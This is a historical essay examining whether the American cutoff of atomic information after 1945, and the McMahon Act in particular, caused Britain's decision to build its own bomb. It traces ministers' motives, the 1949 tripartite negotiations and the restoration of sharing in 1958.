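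Arneson wrote his summary list years afterwards, in a memorandum he produced the day a colleague asked for it, apparently to brief the American delegation to the Bermuda Conference of December 1953. He may not have meant the order as a ranking. But he also recalls that, while the committee was discussing the drafts, Britain announced that it would build large piles to make plutonium. For the American members, this raised "very sharply" the question of whether they should help to build such piles in a country so exposed to attack in a future war.

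Uranium was another source of friction. In July 1945 the committee had allocated all the jointly purchased ore to the United States until the war ended. The State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* records a British request for half of everything received since Japan's defeat, to be shared with Canada. The committee considered this on 15 April, at the same meeting that ended the talks on information. An interim arrangement in July gave Britain half of the new ore. As a result, Britain accumulated more ore than it needed at the time, while the American programme ran short. The Americans were being asked to help build a British pile that would compete with their own for fuel.

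If Attlee's account is right, this can explain only part of the cutoff, because the Americans stopped supplying information when the war ended, months before GEN 75 approved a pile. That first halt seems to have happened because a wartime arrangement lapsed and nobody in Washington was in a hurry to renew it.

Chalk River is a useful comparison because it was far from any likely battlefield and the Americans knew everything that went on there. Acheson's *Memorandum of Conversation* on his talk with Makins records a British offer to list twelve or fourteen technical obstacles on which American answers would help. Makins thought most of them had come up at Chalk River, and that each might delay a particular operation by six months or more. So the Canadians were short of American help too, and the exposure of the British Isles cannot have been the only reason for withholding it. The comparison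 is imperfect because the McMahon Act was already in force when Makins made his offer.

The British programme turned a vague pause in sharing into a definite refusal. If Britain had wanted only a research laboratory, it would have had little use for the drawings of a production pile, and the Americans would have had no request to refuse. They might also have shared more about plants in Canada, since their stated objection was to the location. But there is no sign that the programme led Congress to pass its ban. The ban applied to every foreign country, and Congress did not know what Britain believed it had been promised.

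The American refusal to help with plants was partly a response to plans that Britain had already made, which weakens the claim that the cutoff caused the British programme. The cutoff may still have made Britain more determined afterwards.

### How Congress came to ban sharing

McMahon wanted to move the American atomic programme from the army to a civilian commission. According to Brown, the bill he introduced in December 1945 raised the possibility of some international exchange of scientific information. Its tenth section was called "Dissemination of Information", but by the time Truman signed the Act, the section was called "Control of Information" and contained the ban.

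The change came during a spy scandal. When Truman, Attlee and King met in November, they already knew that a Soviet spy network had been operating in Canada. The public learned of it in February 1946, while Congress was working on the bill. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the wartime atomic laboratory in Montreal and who went to prison for spying. Brown argues that the case strengthened supporters of military secrecy and damaged the scientists who had been campaigning for openness. May said he had acted out of social responsibility, a reason that was hard to distinguish from the arguments many of those scientists were publishing.

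Some people in Britain later blamed the spy case. In a 1951 Commons debate, the MP Raymond Blackburn said that the ban came about because cases like May's had made some Americans think Britain less reliable (Hansard, 1951). The scandal probably helps to explain why Congress wrote such a severe law. It is a poor explanation for the administration's refusal, since Arneson does not mention espionage among the American objections of early 1946.

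Makins remembered a broader cause. In a television interview he gave in later life as Lord Sherfield, he recalled that many members of Congress thought atomic energy was an American secret that could be kept. That belief was reason enough to legislate, even without a British spy. Digital Commonwealth's catalogue summarises him as describing an Act that "abruptly halted the partnership". In the transcript, WGBH's *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information*, he says that the Act came as a considerable shock, but also that the British had by then been trying for about a year to re-establish collaboration.

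Congress also voted without knowing the terms of the wartime agreements. Makins said that the British embassy did little lobbying because going behind the backs of the State Department and the White House was delicate. He also said the British had no idea the administration would keep the agreements from Congress. Truman could have disclosed them, and he knew what was at stake for Britain because Attlee had told him he feared the bill would forbid sharing with any foreign power, including Britain.

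The partnership itself was public. Blackburn had described some details of the Quebec Agreement in the Commons on 30 October 1945, and the next day Truman told reporters that, as far as he could find out, Britain, Canada and the United States were "in equal partnership" in developing atomic energy. Members of Congress could have known from the newspapers that Britain had some kind of claim, but not about the Hyde Park promise of postwar collaboration or Britain's veto over the use of the American bomb.

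### What McMahon said later

The best-known claim about this ignorance, that McMahon would have acted differently had he known of the agreements, rests on Churchill's account of a private conversation. Hansard (1954) records Churchill, by then prime minister again, telling the Commons that he had shown McMahon the Quebec Agreement at the British embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952. When an MP asked whether his summary of the conversation was accurate, Churchill objected to the question on procedural grounds. McMahon had died in July 1952, so he could not be asked to confirm the account.

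A milder version has some independent support. *Atomic Competition* (The Spectator, February 1952), published six weeks after the embassy meeting, reported that McMahon had referred "with something like contrition" to Congress having framed the Act without full knowledge of the wartime agreements, which he blamed on a series of unfortunate circumstances. His regret does not show that Congress would have passed a different law had it known.

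Churchill also had a political reason to repeat the stronger version. On 13 April 1954 he told the Commons that he had raised the subject to prove that his side was "in no way to blame" for the position it found on returning to office (Hansard, 1954). Attlee had his own interest in blaming Congress. He said that an agreement could not be carried out largely because of the Senate (Hansard, 1953). In June 1946, before the bill became law, he had complained that Truman's administration would not honour the agreement.

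Even if McMahon was sincere, he probably could not have changed the outcome. His own first bill had allowed some exchange, and Congress tightened it. When the agreements came before the new congressional atomic energy committee in 1947, the legislators who learned of them were more upset about Britain's veto and its share of the uranium than about any broken promise to Britain, and they wanted to end the agreements. Makins, who had good reason to regret the secrecy, said he was "very doubtful" that telling Congress would have made any difference. Earlier disclosure might have produced a narrow exception for Britain, but it could just as easily have caused the same dispute a year sooner.

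### Refusal without a statute

Between Japan's surrender and the signing of the McMahon Act, the United States largely refused to share atomic information, although no statute prevented it. Makins raised this with Acheson in early 1947. He suggested that the United States could still release information on anything developed before the Act, because it had been obliged to share in that period and legally free to do so, but had not. Acheson replied that he could see no possible legal basis for this, but his note of the conversation records no objection to the claim that the Americans had withheld information while they were free to give it.

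The months before the Act don't show exactly what Washington would have done without it, because everyone involved knew that legislation was coming. Truman gave the pending bill as his reason for not answering Attlee in June, and officials may have been more cautious in the spring because of it. But most of the reasons they gave did not depend on the bill: the UN talks, the registration rule, Britain's exposure to attack and Truman's reading of the November memorandum.

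Without the McMahon Act, British ministers would very probably have faced the same refusal in the autumn of 1946 and the same choice on 8 January 1947. But by November 1947 the United States wanted a larger share of the uranium and was ready to bargain for it. Without the Act, its negotiators could have offered plant information in return. Arneson says that in the exchanges that followed, the Act kept the Americans from sharing as much as Britain wanted.

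## Stated motives: which ones depended on the cutoff

When GEN 163 met in January 1947, the Americans had been refusing to help with British plants for most of a year. Bevin came close to justifying the bomb as a reply to that refusal. But ministers and their advisers also gave reasons unrelated to American secrecy, some of which predated the refusal.

Much of the best-known evidence comes from interviews that people gave decades later, and some accounts mix it with the minutes. Brown, for instance, places two of Bevin's remarks in the January 1947 meeting. Bevin's objection to an American monopoly is in the minutes, but the "Union Jack" remark is Perrin's recollection of the October 1946 meeting on the enrichment plant.

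### Reasons on paper, 1941 to 1947

The Chiefs of Staff had the simplest reason, advising in October 1945 that the best defence against an atomic bomb was "the deterrent effect that the possession of the means of retaliation would have" on an aggressor. Wheeler explains that Britain's people and factories were crowded together and within reach of enemy aircraft based nearby. The Chiefs did not expect a war soon. They wanted the bomb for a danger ten years away, since their planning looked ahead to 1957.

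British worry about a Soviet bomb predated Attlee's government. In mid-1943 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asked whether England could "afford to neglect so potent an air arm while Russia develops it". Groves later recalled Churchill arguing in Washington that summer that Britain needed atomic energy to protect its independence against Russian blackmail. Churchill was then trying to get the Americans to resume sharing, and a Soviet threat was a useful argument. Cherwell's question is better evidence because it comes from the prime minister's own files.

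Reluctance to depend on the Americans goes back even further. In 1941, just before the Maud report appeared, Cherwell told Churchill that he would not press the United States to take on the work. However much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse" to putting himself "completely at his mercy". The British then believed they were ahead, and Washington had not refused them anything.

Churchill also wanted a British bomb while the alliance was working. Kimball (2022), in *The Atomic Bomb and the Special Relationship*, describes Churchill's last atomic discussion with Roosevelt, at Alexandria on 15 February 1945. Churchill read out a proposal for Britain to develop its own bomb after the war, and Roosevelt "made no objection of any kind". Five months earlier the two men had initialled the Hyde Park promise of full postwar collaboration. The episode shows that a British leader could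 expect full American help and still want a national bomb, though it is not evidence of Attlee's views.

Attlee at first hoped for international cooperation. He wrote to Truman in September 1945 that the new conditions called for "acts of faith", including towards the Soviet Union. In the Cabinet debate before Attlee's November visit to Washington, Bevin said Britain had "everything to gain and little to lose" by letting Russia know how to make the bomb. Oxford University Press' *Clement Attlee and the bomb* (2015) presents the later decision to build a weapon as a victory of national interest over internationalism as the Cold War gathered pace. That account fits Attlee's general outlook but fits the dates less well, because GEN 75 approved the plutonium pile in December 1945, before the UN commission on atomic energy had begun work. Attlee was therefore pursuing both policies from the start.

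By late 1946 Attlee was preparing for Britain to manage alone. On 27 November he wrote to Bevin, who was in New York, that Britain should not give the Americans "the impression that we cannot get on without them; for we can". According to *What's the Context?*, Attlee still hoped for collaboration, but he insisted that the British government, not the American one, should decide whether to put an atomic plant in Britain. He was telling his foreign secretary how to handle a negotiation, so he had reason to sound confident. The remark shows that he thought Britain could do without American help, but it doesn't explain why he wanted a bomb.

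Bevin gave a reason at GEN 163: "We could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly of this new development." The minutes record little else of the discussion, so later interpretations rely heavily on this sentence. Wheeler thinks Bevin was far more concerned with Anglo-American relations than with the Soviet threat, and he connects the remark to the McMahon Act, which people in London regarded as a betrayal.

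The resentment was real. The American ambassador, Douglas (1947), reported to Washington that Bevin had told him in June 1947 of a feeling in Britain that the United States had not observed the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements.

A monopoly is different from a refusal to share, however. The United States had been the only country with atomic bombs since July 1945, and even with a full exchange of information it would have stayed the only one until another country built its own. Bevin may have been objecting to American secrecy or to the fact that no other country had the weapon.

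Bevin's remarks about the enrichment plant in October 1946 help to settle this. The World Socialist Movement's *How they decided to have (and keep) the Bomb*, a hostile review of the documents Hennessy collected, quotes the minute. Bevin argued that even with the American information, "there would still be strong grounds for proceeding" with the plant. He was probably answering the suggestion that ministers should wait until they had approached Truman again. This is the closest any minister in the record comes to considering the counterfactual, and Bevin's answer was that full exchange would not have changed his mind. He was trying to win an argument over money, and was talking about only one plant, but he had no need to make the point so strongly if he thought American help would be enough.

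### Reasons remembered

Perrin's 1982 account conveys emotion that is missing from the minutes. He remembered Bevin saying, "We've got to have this thing over here, whatever it costs", before the line about the Union Jack. According to the World Socialist Movement's review, Bevin had raised the American ban on sharing with Byrnes, the secretary of state, and had come away humiliated. Lewis's *Cabinets and the Bomb*, another review of Hennessy's book, adds that Bevin did not want any other foreign secretary to be "talked to or at" in the same way.

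If Perrin's memory was accurate, Bevin cared about being treated as an equal. Neither American information nor American bombs on British airfields would have given him that, since he wanted a British weapon in Britain. He was angry because of a conversation about the cutoff, but his concern for standing did not depend on the American refusal, although the refusal sharpened it.

Perrin also recalled Portal telling him, "if Bevin hadn't come in then, we wouldn't have had that bomb". The remark is Portal's opinion as Perrin remembered it, and it exaggerates Bevin's role, since the first British bomb used plutonium.

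Denis Rickett, who had been an assistant to Sir John Anderson and went to Washington with Attlee in November 1945, also remembered Bevin as impatient to get on with the work. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he recalled that the British delegation wanted a full exchange of information, including on large plants. The British also thought it important not to let talks on international control divert them from building their own plants, and Rickett believed Bevin felt this particularly strongly. Kimball repeats a similar joke about Bernard Baruch, the American who presented the plan for UN control in 1946. "Let's forget the Baroosh and get on with the fissle," Bevin allegedly said. Kimball himself calls the quip alleged, and it may be invented. Rickett's recollection is more useful because he described British officials as wanting both American information and British plants.

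Years afterwards, Attlee told his biographer Kenneth Harris that without a bomb "we would have put ourselves entirely in the hands of the Americans". He said that at the time there was no NATO and nobody could be sure the United States would not go back to isolationism. Taylor quotes a similar remark in *After Hiroshima, why did Britain need the bomb?*, where Attlee added that the American position "wasn't awfully clear always".

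Attlee's recollection is plausible, but hindsight has shaped it. NATO dates from 1949, so nobody could have cited its absence as a motive in January 1947. The historian John Saville, reviewing Harris's biography, complained that its text gives no specific references for its quotations, so readers can't easily tell when Attlee made this remark or what question he was answering.

Makins confirmed in his interview with WGBH that British officials feared American withdrawal, having seen two wars begin without American involvement in Europe. But he was explaining why Attlee would not accept a federal Europe, which some Americans wanted and which might have let the United States step back. He did not connect the fear to the bomb.

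When Makins did talk about the bomb, he described it as a natural and even inevitable step for a country that was the centre of the Commonwealth and had just won a war. He mentioned the lack of American help separately, as the reason Britain had to go ahead on its own. In his recollection, at least, the cutoff affected how Britain built the bomb but had little to do with its decision to build one.

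Quinlan found several of these motives in the Cabinet papers, including prestige, a seat at disarmament talks, influence over Washington and a contribution to Western deterrence. He noted that ministers rarely explained how a British bomb would influence the Americans. He also found almost no trace of the idea that a great nation should not put its ultimate trust in anyone else. That idea sounds close to what Attlee told Harris, but Attlee was worried specifically about the United States of the 1940s. Quinlan was summing up six decades of documents, most of them from well after 1947, so his list is a better guide to why Britain kept the bomb than to why it built one.

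### The case against a British bomb

Blackett opposed the very idea of a British bomb, regardless of its price or whether the Americans helped. He thought Soviet suspicion of the bomb would lead to aggressive moves against Britain, which would then seem to justify having it. He believed a neutral Britain could help break this cycle by relying on conventional forces, which would be enough to deter a Soviet attack even once Moscow had atomic weapons.

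The last step of Blackett's argument was weak. The Chiefs thought that Britain was unusually vulnerable to atomic attack, and conventional forces could not retaliate on the same scale. Attlee agreed with Blackett that people should not exaggerate the Soviet threat, but he rejected Blackett's conclusion.

American policy would have made little difference to Blackett's case against a British bomb. The bomb would still have alarmed Moscow even if Washington had shared everything, and Britain would have been even further from neutrality if the United States had supplied the weapons. If Attlee had accepted the argument, he would have had good reason to stop the programme whatever the Americans did.

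Makins remembered Sir Henry Tizard as a second scientific opponent, with different reasons from Blackett's. Wheeler counts Blackett as the only dissenter among the official advisers of this period, and dates Tizard's dispute with Portal over the place of atomic weapons in defence spending to 1949 and after. Makins may therefore have been thinking of a later moment.

Dalton and Cripps had a strong case on cost, since the enrichment plant would have cost more than the pile and its separation plant together. But their objection covered only part of the programme, and the records of the meeting do not show either man arguing that Britain should do without a bomb. Hardly anyone raised a moral objection. Quinlan notes how rarely ethics comes up in the Cabinet papers, and the World Socialist Movement's review, though sympathetic to principled opposition, found that ministers who resisted the programme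 did so because of money.

The objection that a British bomb would cost too much depended on American policy. Full exchange of information would have weakened it, because American plant drawings would have saved Britain some expensive mistakes. But an offer of American bombs would have strengthened it, because Dalton and Cripps could have asked why Britain should pay to make its own.

### Each motive without the cutoff

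The table shows whether each of the five motives in this evidence would have applied in three versions of a past without the McMahon Act. "Applies" means that the motive would have been about as strong as it actually was. The entries in the last column depend a good deal on who would have controlled the bombs.

| Motive | Refusal without a statute | Full exchange | American bombs for Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
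| Great-power standing | Applies | Applies | Applies, though less if Britain controls the bombs |
| Deterring a future Soviet bomb | Applies | Applies | Weaker, and much weaker if Britain controls the bombs |
| Insurance against American withdrawal | Applies | Applies | Applies if the United States controls the bombs; weaker if Britain does |
| Refusing an American monopoly | Applies | Weaker | Applies if the United States controls the bombs; weaker if Britain does |
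| Winning back collaboration | Applies | Gone | Mostly gone |

None of the five motives depended on the McMahon Act itself. All of them would have applied in full if Washington had refused to help even though no law forbade it. Bevin would have faced the same monopoly, and Attlee's appeal to Truman would still have gone unanswered.

Britain's wish to resist an American monopoly and win back collaboration did depend on the United States refusing to share its atomic knowledge with its allies. Full exchange would have removed part of Bevin's complaint by ending the American monopoly on that knowledge, though the Americans would still have had the only bombs. Britain would also have had no collaboration to win back.

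Winning back American collaboration has less contemporary evidence behind it than any other motive on the list. *What's the Context?* mentions the hope of securing American cooperation but does not present it as the whole explanation. A British bomb did eventually help. Makins thought it had made American secrecy rather pointless by the 1950s, but this does not show that ministers in 1947 were counting on that effect.

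The other three motives came from Britain's position in the world and did not depend on the cutoff. Ministers expected Britain to remain a great power, the Chiefs expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb, and nobody in London could be certain that American forces would stay in Europe. The United States could have shared its designs for the Hanford piles and still withdrawn its troops. If anything, full exchange would have made a British bomb more attractive as insurance against withdrawal, because the bomb would have cost less.

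The cutoff probably strengthened the insurance motive. Washington had read its wartime promises narrowly once the war was over, and British ministers could reasonably wonder whether it would do the same with a promise to defend them. But some people in London had recognised this risk before the cutoff. Cherwell, for example, worried in 1941 about Britain being at America's mercy.

American bombs are the hardest case to judge. A stockpile under British control would have done much to deter the Soviet Union and made Britain much less dependent on American decisions in a crisis, though Britain would still have relied on Washington to replace or add to the bombs. A stockpile under American orders would have offered no insurance against an American withdrawal, since the Americans could have taken the bombs with them.

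### How far to trust the reasons

The arguments people made for the bomb were the ones they thought would persuade their colleagues, and not necessarily the ones that had convinced them. The Chiefs were advising on a weapon that would bring money and importance to the armed forces, especially the air force. In October Bevin was trying to overcome objections to the cost. This doesn't mean that they were insincere. Quinlan found less institutional pressure in the papers than critics of the bomb had supposed, though he thought the air force was always very keen on its atomic role.

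Hennessy warns in the British Academy volume that reading the minutes is nothing like having a microphone in the Cabinet Room, because the Cabinet Office wrote them in an austere style. He thinks instinct and emotion influenced atomic decisions alongside strategy. A minute-taker would tend to leave out instinct, while an interviewer decades later would welcome it, so both kinds of source are likely to be lopsided.

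A complete record of ministers' motives would still not settle whether Britain would have built the bomb without the Act, because it would not show how much each motive mattered. If fear of a Soviet bomb was enough on its own, ministers would have made the same decisions without Bevin's resentment. If they needed several reasons together to justify the cost, losing one might have stopped part of the programme. By Perrin's account, the October meeting was about to reject the enrichment plant, which suggests that losing one reason could have stopped that plant. There is no comparable sign that ministers hesitated over the bomb in January.

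Churchill's return to office in 1951 offers a rare check on the motives, because he expected American help. He was confident that he could shame Truman's administration into giving Britain a reasonable share of what the Americans had made, and he doubted whether Britain needed to produce its own bombs. He argued that Britain should have "the art rather than the article", meaning the knowledge of how to make the weapon without the weapon itself. Brown writes that Cherwell soon talked him out of this, arguing that Britain should not rely exclusively on the United States. Cherwell had given him much the same advice ten years earlier, before the Americans had a bomb.

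## Periods when American access varied

When Churchill briefly hoped in 1951 to rely on American help, the amount on offer had risen and fallen several times over the previous ten years. If the cutoff drove the British programme, Britain should have wanted its own bomb more in the periods when the Americans withheld information and less when they offered to share it.

A government that wants a bomb may want to produce it in its own factories, to have its own air force hold finished bombs, or to control the decision to use them. An ally can satisfy one of these wants without satisfying the others. American and British officials bargained over all three together in 1949, so their talks are the most useful evidence of what Britain would have accepted in place of its own programme.

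### The wartime interruption

In the autumn of 1941 Britain could have joined the American project on good terms. Bush and James Conant, another of Roosevelt's chief science advisers, had at first wondered whether the American work should continue at all. Brown argues that Britain responded coolly to Roosevelt's proposal partly because imperialism blinded the British to the economic realities.

When the Americans began to restrict what they shared, British officials worked out the cost of an independent programme. Their advisers recommended trying again to cooperate before starting one, and the two projects merged after the Quebec Agreement. British scientists went to work in North America, and Britain built no large plant until after the war.

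Britain had therefore preferred its own project while the Americans were offering a partnership, then sought a partnership once they were holding back. Britain would have done the opposite if exclusion alone had made it want a national programme. The wartime shortage of steel and skilled workers explains the change better. The government could rely on American factories as long as they produced a bomb before Germany did.

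Britain gave up production but not its claim to control or possession. The Quebec Agreement included a consent clause, and Churchill planned a postwar British bomb. The wartime merger is weak evidence of what a peacetime government would have done with the same offer, because Attlee had no war to win and more time to build.

### What Washington was ready to offer in 1949

The next chance of a real partnership came six years later. In the meantime, the modus vivendi of January 1948 allowed a limited exchange of information but left the statutory ban in place. It also cancelled Britain's wartime right of consent, which was one of the main American aims in the negotiations, according to a State Department record. This left Britain, which had no bombs of its own, without a formal say over the use of American ones.

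Neither government liked the arrangement. The British complained that exchange had never begun in some approved subjects and was narrowing in the others. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, describes a meeting at Princeton in January 1949 at which American officials and scientists reconsidered the whole relationship. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, hosted the meeting.

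The Princeton group reduced the American case against a British programme to three objections. An enemy could more easily disable British plants, the plants would at first use scarce uranium inefficiently, and copying American facilities would waste British money and scientists. The group thought that helping Britain could speed up the British bomb but would not affect when the Soviet Union got one. Nobody in the group wanted to block the British. They favoured a full exchange of information, including on weapons, if the three countries placed their plants where military strategy required.

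On 2 March the State Department, the Defense Department and the Commission agreed that, as far as practicable, the large plants and weapon factories would be in the United States and Canada. The United States would be mainly responsible for making the bombs needed for joint defence, and Britain would store their nuclear parts only as far as common war plans required. British and Canadian work combined should need no more than a tenth of the available uranium over the next five years. Truman approved the policy that spring.

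Britain had already received a blunter offer. *Bomb offer exposed* (Denison, 1992) describes a Chiefs of Staff record from February 1949. In it General Sir William Morgan, who commanded the British army staff in Washington, told the Chiefs that General Dwight Eisenhower had "quite clearly proposed" that Britain might abandon its atomic programme in return for a number of bombs. Wheeler, whom Denison consulted, was surprised and took the offer to mean bombs that British aircraft could carry to targets of Britain's choosing. John Kent, the historian who found the document, said Britain refused because accepting would have shown that it depended on the Americans.

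The evidence does not support all of this. Denison calls Eisenhower chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, but that post did not exist until August 1949, and in February he was only advising the Pentagon informally. The policy agreed a few weeks later tied any bombs in Britain to common war plans, so Washington was not offering bombs for Britain to use as it liked. Denison also says it is unclear whether the Cabinet considered the offer. Kent's explanation is plausible, but Morgan's account of a conversation does not show how ministers would have answered a formal proposal.

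John Simpson, another historian whom Denison consulted, objected that American law forbade anyone to discuss such a deal with the British. This overstates the restriction, because Truman's officials spent much of the rest of 1949 discussing one and kept the congressional atomic energy committee informed.

Congress was still the larger obstacle. On 14 July Truman and Acheson, now secretary of state, presented the policy to congressional leaders at Blair House. Senator Arthur Vandenberg asked whether the United States could make all the weapons and set some aside for Britain. Acheson called this completely unrealistic. Officials told Vandenberg that the British already knew from their war work how to make a bomb, but he was unconvinced. McMahon, who now chaired the committee, had said two weeks earlier that he would rather persuade the British to stop making fissile material. He later regretted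 how Congress had framed the Act, but that does not mean he favoured a British programme.

The committee's next meetings were difficult too. According to the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949), Senator Bourke Hickenlooper said on 27 July that he found any proposal to give away American secrets "offensive". Senator Eugene Millikin thought the Americans had the stronger position and could get what they wanted from the British by being firm. Acheson calmed the committee by accepting that an agreement would need the support of Congress as well as the president.

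The officials who would have to carry out an agreement disagreed about whether the McMahon Act allowed one. Joseph Volpe, the Commission's lawyer, argued that the Act's clause on common defence and security authorised technical cooperation. Gordon Dean, one of the commissioners, replied that the Act barred sharing any data of industrial value until Congress found that adequate international safeguards existed. Truman thought he could make an agreement that strengthened American defence, and that the Act was unconstitutional if it prevented him.

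In 1946 the American administration refused to help Britain before any law required it to refuse. By 1949 the administration wanted an agreement, but the Act and the committee that oversaw it were obstacles. The Act therefore mattered more to Britain in 1949 than it had when British ministers authorised the bomb.

### The tripartite talks

Early in September 1949 American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test, which the British Academy chronology dates to 29 August. Talks between the United States, Britain and Canada opened in Washington on 20 September, and three days later Truman announced the Soviet test.

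On 24 September Sir John Cockcroft, the director of Harwell, said Britain wanted a complete atomic programme of its own and full cooperation with no bars to the exchange of information, though it could share some facilities, such as a weapons test site. The Canadians also wanted full cooperation, except on weapons, in which they had no interest.

According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1949), the British programme at the end of September consisted of two piles and a "low separation" plant, which would enrich uranium only part of the way to bomb grade. The British delegates believed Britain had the resources and information to carry it out, "including the fabrication and testing of atomic weapons". They had reason to sound confident in a negotiation, but the programme was well advanced by then. The three delegations agreed that there would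 be enough uranium for this programme, the Canadian one and an expanded American one, which weakened the American argument that British plants would use up scarce ore.

In November three American officials, including Arneson, spent two weeks in Britain inspecting the work. They concluded that the two piles and their chemical plants were so far along that stopping them would be unwise. Work had hardly started on a third pile and had made little progress on the enrichment plant, but they suspected that political reasons would make the British reluctant to cancel the enrichment plant. They recommended pressing Britain to drop the third pile and to build only a pilot enrichment plant.

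When the negotiators met again on 28 November, Sir Oliver Franks, the British ambassador, said Britain was willing to integrate its work with the American programme, but needed a small but complete programme of its own to take advantage of future civilian uses. In the written proposal that followed, Britain said that even if the three countries cooperated completely on military matters, it would still want staff and factories in the United Kingdom making atomic weapons, and a certain number of bombs ready for use in British hands.

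The Americans who studied the proposal that afternoon saw little chance of agreement. Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, gave their answer on 2 December. Arneson (1949), in *The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee to the British Secretary*, sent the British a text of Wilson's remarks and explained that they were not a formal proposal.

Wilson wanted to increase the three countries' collective strength in atomic weapons as quickly as possible. He said the British proposal took too little account of what the Americans had learned about weapons since the war and the production capacity they had built. He argued that leading British scientists working inside the American programme could draw on a large body of existing knowledge, and American factories could quickly put any improvement into a substantial number of bombs. If they instead spent the next several years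 building a separate weapons establishment, they would have little time to improve weapon designs. He acknowledged that his plan would curtail the weapons work Britain had proposed for the next few years.

Under the terms Hewlett and Duncan give, Britain would limit itself to two piles, the plants to process their fuel, and research at Harwell. It would exchange its plutonium for American weapons. British scientists would join all parts of the American programme, and the two countries would share information fully. Britain could still make any weapon component it wanted, provided this did not harm the joint effort.

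Penney replied that the plan would be logical if the two countries were one. Omond Solandt, a Canadian delegate, thought it reasonable if war was possible in the next few years. Wilson's case was strong if the aim was to have as many good bombs as possible for a war Britain and the United States would fight together. It did not cover what would happen if the two governments disagreed, or if the Americans changed their minds after Britain sent its weapon designers abroad.

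Cockcroft and Penney went to see Wilson that afternoon, and he assured them that no part of the American programme would be closed to British scientists. They said that accepting the plan would mean postponing Britain's own weapons, which was conceivable for some time, but that Britain would eventually want its own weapons establishment. Wilson thought such an establishment could be part of the joint effort. Cockcroft and Penney took the American ideas back to London and expected to answer before Congress met on 3 January 1950.

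### Britain's answer

The Wanganui Chronicle's *Partnership In Atomic Weapons* (1949), a United Press report from Washington dated 12 December, said that negotiators had drafted a tentative agreement under which only the United States would produce atomic bombs. Britain and Canada were supposedly willing to "give up any idea of producing bombs of their own" in return for less American secrecy.

The official evidence contradicts most of this. Ten days earlier the Americans had sent London ideas for discussion, not a draft agreement, and Cockcroft and Penney had said that Britain would eventually want to make its own weapons. Canada had no plans to build a bomb, so it had none to give up. On 14 December the Foreign Office minister Christopher Mayhew told the Commons that the talks were exploratory and had not finished (Hansard 1949). The United Press also reported that Britain had never used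 its right to half of the most important foreign uranium, although Arneson describes an equal division of new ore from July 1946. The report's diplomatic sources may have been describing the outcome Washington hoped for.

The British proposal that TIME reported, with American production for at least three years, fits the records much better. Cockcroft and Penney had called a suspension of a few years conceivable. TIME wrote that Britain would "suspend actual atomic production", but the suspension probably applied only to making bombs, because the American plan needed plutonium from the two British piles to exchange for weapons.

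The table sets the British position of late November beside the American plan and the British offer in TIME.

| Issue | Britain, 28 November | United States, late November and 2 December | Britain, as TIME reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Part of a small but complete programme | Two piles, with their plutonium exchanged for American weapons | Production suspended, though probably only of bombs |
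| Making bombs | In Britain | In the United States, though Britain could make some components | In the United States for at least three years |
| Bombs in Britain | Some, ready for use in British hands | A limited number, for use only under common war plans | Some in storage |
| Information | Full exchange | Full exchange, with British scientists inside the American programme | Full exchange |

TIME did not report who would have controlled the bombs stored in Britain. Control had been the most important disagreement between the two governments in November, when Britain wanted to hold ready-to-use bombs itself and the Americans would allow their use only under common war plans. If the rest of TIME's report was right, the British had conceded a lot on production, since they no longer insisted on making the bombs themselves immediately.

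The talks ended before the two governments reached agreement. On 3 February 1950 British authorities charged Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Harwell who had worked on the Manhattan Project, with passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The government historians' blog *What's the Context?* says that the three countries suspended the talks when Fuchs was arrested, but that the case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation.

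Fuchs's arrest probably ended a negotiation that still had some chance of success. After the Soviet test the congressional committee was much friendlier, and in October even Hickenlooper seemed satisfied with Acheson's account of the talks. Truman told an official that he favoured a partnership with Britain and Canada and would take the matter to the country if it became a partisan issue. But Congress had not seen a finished agreement, and in July Hickenlooper had objected to the substance of sharing as well as the procedure. Even without the arrest, the negotiators would have needed an agreement that both Congress and the Chiefs of Staff in London could accept.

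The idea of exchanging bombs for plutonium outlasted the talks. In *Cooperation with the U.K. and Canada in the Field of Atomic Weapons*, Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, told Acheson in 1951 that the Defense Department was withdrawing a proposal it had made in January. The department had wanted to exchange finished American bombs for British plutonium while sharing only the information needed to support the trade. Lovett explained that officials had concluded they could not limit disclosure so narrowly, and that it was a bad time to ask Congress to change the law. The proposal failed inside the American government, so it does not show whether Britain would have accepted.

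Britain also tried to regain some control over American weapons. Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*, traces how British governments, beginning with Attlee's visit to Truman in December 1950, pressed the Americans to agree formally to consult them before using the atomic bomb. The Americans insisted on making that decision alone. Britain hosted important American air bases, so it risked early atomic attack in a war that another government might start. More American bombs in Britain would not have solved this problem, and could have made it worse, unless Britain had a say in their use.

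### Sharing restored, 1957 to 1958

The United States resumed sharing weapon information on a large scale in 1958. By then Britain had tested its own atomic bomb and had started testing hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic explosion to set off a much more powerful one. The first two hydrogen bomb tests, in May and June 1957, gave disappointing yields of about 0.3 and 0.2 megatons. In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Later that month Eisenhower, now president, met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and they agreed to work towards closer atomic cooperation.

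Congress then amended the 1954 atomic energy law that had replaced the McMahon Act, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. Within months the Americans had given Britain information on nine of their weapons. British factories later made their own version of one, the Mark 28 hydrogen bomb, for British aircraft. After a 1959 amendment to the agreement, Britain also sent plutonium to the United States and received enriched uranium and tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons. Wilson had proposed a similar trade ten years earlier, but under his proposal Britain would have received finished American bombs instead of materials for its own.

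After sharing resumed, Britain went on making warheads and kept them in its own forces, but it relied much more on American designs. This is roughly what one would expect under full exchange, the second version of the counterfactual, and it supports the view that American information would have changed the British programme without replacing it.

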